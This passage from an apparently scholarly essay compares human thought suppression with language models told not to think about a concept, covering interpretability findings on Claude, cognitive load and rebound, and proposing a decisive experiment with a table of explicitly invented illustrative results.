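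The zone is named for something the experiment would still have to show. To calibrate it, Peng and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the beginning of an answer, keeping the function words and replacing most of the others with placeholders. The rule produced this text without checking for forbidden content, so a model's reasoning can also fall into the zone without any monitoring.

Gurnee and colleagues have better evidence that a model uses a concept to avoid it. They gave Claude 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. For that sentence, they asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier layers in which the lens works hardly affected Claude's answer when it was asked for the country described, but made it about five times as likely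 to answer "France" when asked for a different one.

Dehaene and colleagues compare the earlier layers to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back a habitual response. But explaining the result doesn't require a monitor. Claude has to work out which country the sentence describes before it can name a different one, and removing "France" may have destroyed that information.

Cognitive load is also hard to match between people and models. A nine-digit number takes up a person's attention because they have to rehearse it, but it would hardly burden a model that can look the digits up in its prompt. Mann and colleagues' distracting text only puts more words between the prohibition and the measurement, without giving the model a second task.

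An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is closer to the cognitive load placed on people. While copying a sentence, Claude had to concentrate on either two concepts or one concept and a sum. The two concepts barely interfered with each other. When one was among the top ten words in the lens at a token, the other was too in 46 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent in a control that combined separate single-task trials. A concept and the answer to the sum shared a token in only 9 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent in the control. The answer reached the top five words in 95 per cent of trials when the sum was the only mental task, and in 72 per cent when Claude also had to think about a concept.

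Calculation therefore looks like a better load for a model than extra text. But both instructions in this experiment told Claude to think of something, so we don't know whether a sum would disrupt suppression. If attention tagging is the right explanation, it may not, because a model that gives the forbidden word less attention from the start doesn't have to search for distractions, so there may be no search for the sum to interrupt.

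Models don't tire as people do. A standard model passes every token through the same number of layers, whether it is the tenth or the ten-thousandth. An instruction can still lose influence as a text grows, because the model divides its attention between the instruction and everything that follows. This can look like the fatigue that people need rest to recover from, but repeating the instruction should restore most of the model's control.

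The least explored difference is what happens when the prohibition ends. None of the four papers tests this, and neither do the experiments by Lindsey, Rana, or Candussio and colleagues. Mann and colleagues use "rebound" for what would be called immediate enhancement in people, so none of these results is evidence for or against rebound as the term is used for people.

A rebound in a model would also need a different explanation. In people, the effects of suppression persist after they leave the laboratory. A conversation doesn't change a model's long-term connections, as Dehaene and colleagues note, so a new conversation would normally start with no trace of the ban. Within the same conversation, the text still contains the ban and whatever the model wrote while obeying it. A passage about cows that avoids mentioning sheep might later make "sheep" more likely, much as distractions do in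 negative cuing. Experimenters could test this by replacing the passage with one on an unrelated topic before lifting the ban.

### Does noticing a lapse cause it?

In Wegner's model, monitoring comes before a lapse and helps to cause it. The words "damn" and "fail", which Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude's activations, would be a reaction to a lapse, if they concern one at all. Dehaene and colleagues see a similarity to error monitoring, people's ability to detect their own mistakes, but detecting a mistake doesn't explain why it happened.

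The reaction could still cause the next lapse by drawing attention back to the forbidden concept, or it could have no effect, as another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests. They asked Claude to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low, then began its answer for it, committing it to the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet Claude went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. When they began its answer with a factual error, other words for conflict appeared, and Claude nearly always corrected itself or stopped. Signs of conflict in the activations can therefore occur with or without a correction.

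Researchers could test whether the reaction causes further lapses by removing the directions for "damn" and "fail" while Claude copies the sentence. If the forbidden concept then appeared at fewer of the later tokens, the reaction would have been helping to keep it active. They could also add these directions before the concept appears and see whether it comes up sooner.

### Traces of a suppressed object in the brain

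The closest human parallel to the probe results comes from research on visual imagery. In *Measuring Thought-Control Failure* (2019), Kwok, Leys and colleagues asked people not to imagine a coloured object, such as a red apple or green broccoli, then showed a red pattern to one eye and a green pattern to the other. People tend to see one pattern at a time, and imagining a colour beforehand makes them more likely to see the pattern in that colour. Trying not to imagine the object had a similar effect, even when people reported succeeding, but replacing the object with another thought did not.

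Two members of that team, Roger Koenig-Robert and Joel Pearson, then looked for the suppressed object in brain scans. In *Decoding Nonconscious Thought Representations during Successful Thought Suppression* (2020), they trained a classifier on the brain activity of people visualising the objects and applied it to people suppressing them. The classifier identified the suppressed object from activity in visual areas more often than chance, even when people reported that they had succeeded in suppressing it.

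This is similar to finding "white bear" in the activations of a model that never writes the words. In both cases, a classifier detects something that the person's report or the model's output doesn't show. Both results also share a limitation, because understanding which object to avoid may be enough to leave a trace. Koenig-Robert and Pearson compared suppressing with visualising, so their result doesn't show that suppression leaves a stronger trace than hearing the object mentioned.

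People may have briefly pictured the apple without noticing or admitting it, which is another possible explanation for the human result but doesn't apply to models. A brain scan can't easily distinguish a brief image from a faint one that lasts. But Kwok and colleagues' experiments show that the trace affects what people see next, whereas a probe reading alone doesn't show such an effect in a model.

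### What experiment would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would independently vary whether the target is absent, mentioned or forbidden; whether participants are under load; and whether the measurement comes before or after the experimenters lift the ban. Experimenters could test all twelve combinations in both people and models.

In the model version, the prompt that forbids the target could be "Do not think about sheep while you write", and the control that only mentions it could be "Some people think about sheep while they write". Both put the target in nearly the same place, which avoids the word-order problem in Ramnauth and Scassellati's prompts. The same prompts about umbrellas would show how often sheep come up when the prompt doesn't mention them. The model would copy a sentence, either alone or while working out a sum. Every prompt would then continue with "You can now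 write about anything you like", which lifts the ban without naming the target again.

People could type out the same sentence with or without the sum, then write freely. The instruction would stay on the screen for half of them, as it stays in a model's prompt. If the target came back less often in this group, having to remember the instruction would be part of why people lapse.

These invented results show what the full ironic pattern would look like. Each figure is the percentage of moments when the target is active.

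| Stage | Absent | Mentioned | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in force, no load | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Ban in force, with load | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| Ban lifted, no load earlier | 5 | 20 | 28 |
| Ban lifted, load earlier | 5 | 20 | 30 |

Compared with the mention control, the prohibition lowers the figure by 15 points without load but raises it by 10 points with load, which is immediate enhancement. Load therefore changes the effect of the prohibition by 25 points. After the prohibition ends, the figure is 8 to 10 points higher than in the control, which is a rebound. If the four figures in the last column were 15, 25, 15 and 15, the forbidden target would be more active than an absent one at every stage, but the prohibition would never have backfired.

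Experimenters should count the copied tokens at which the target appears, because recording only whether it appears could leave the measure no room to rise. They should also choose their main measure in advance, because different measures can give different results in models, as they do in people. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the lens. The same instruction hardly moved a probe for Python code from which they had removed the part that the lens reads, whereas real Python code moved it much further.

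Experimenters can run a prompt thousands of times, but they learn about only one target and one wording. They would need many targets and several wordings, especially since "don't think about X" and "X is irrelevant" had such different effects. The human version would need hundreds of people in each group to detect an effect as small as the average rebound. Experimenters would also have to check that the sum was a burden, for example by testing whether it makes people and models worse at keeping a target in mind when told to.

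If people and models both showed the full pattern, the causes could still differ. Researchers could test this in models by removing the forbidden concept from the earlier layers, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "France". Without load, removal should make the model worse at avoiding the concept, as it did in their experiment. Under heavy load, Wegner's theory implies that removal should reduce lapses, because the search for the target would continue but could no longer bring in effective distractions. If removal made avoidance worse under load too, the concept would be helping the model follow the instruction in both cases.
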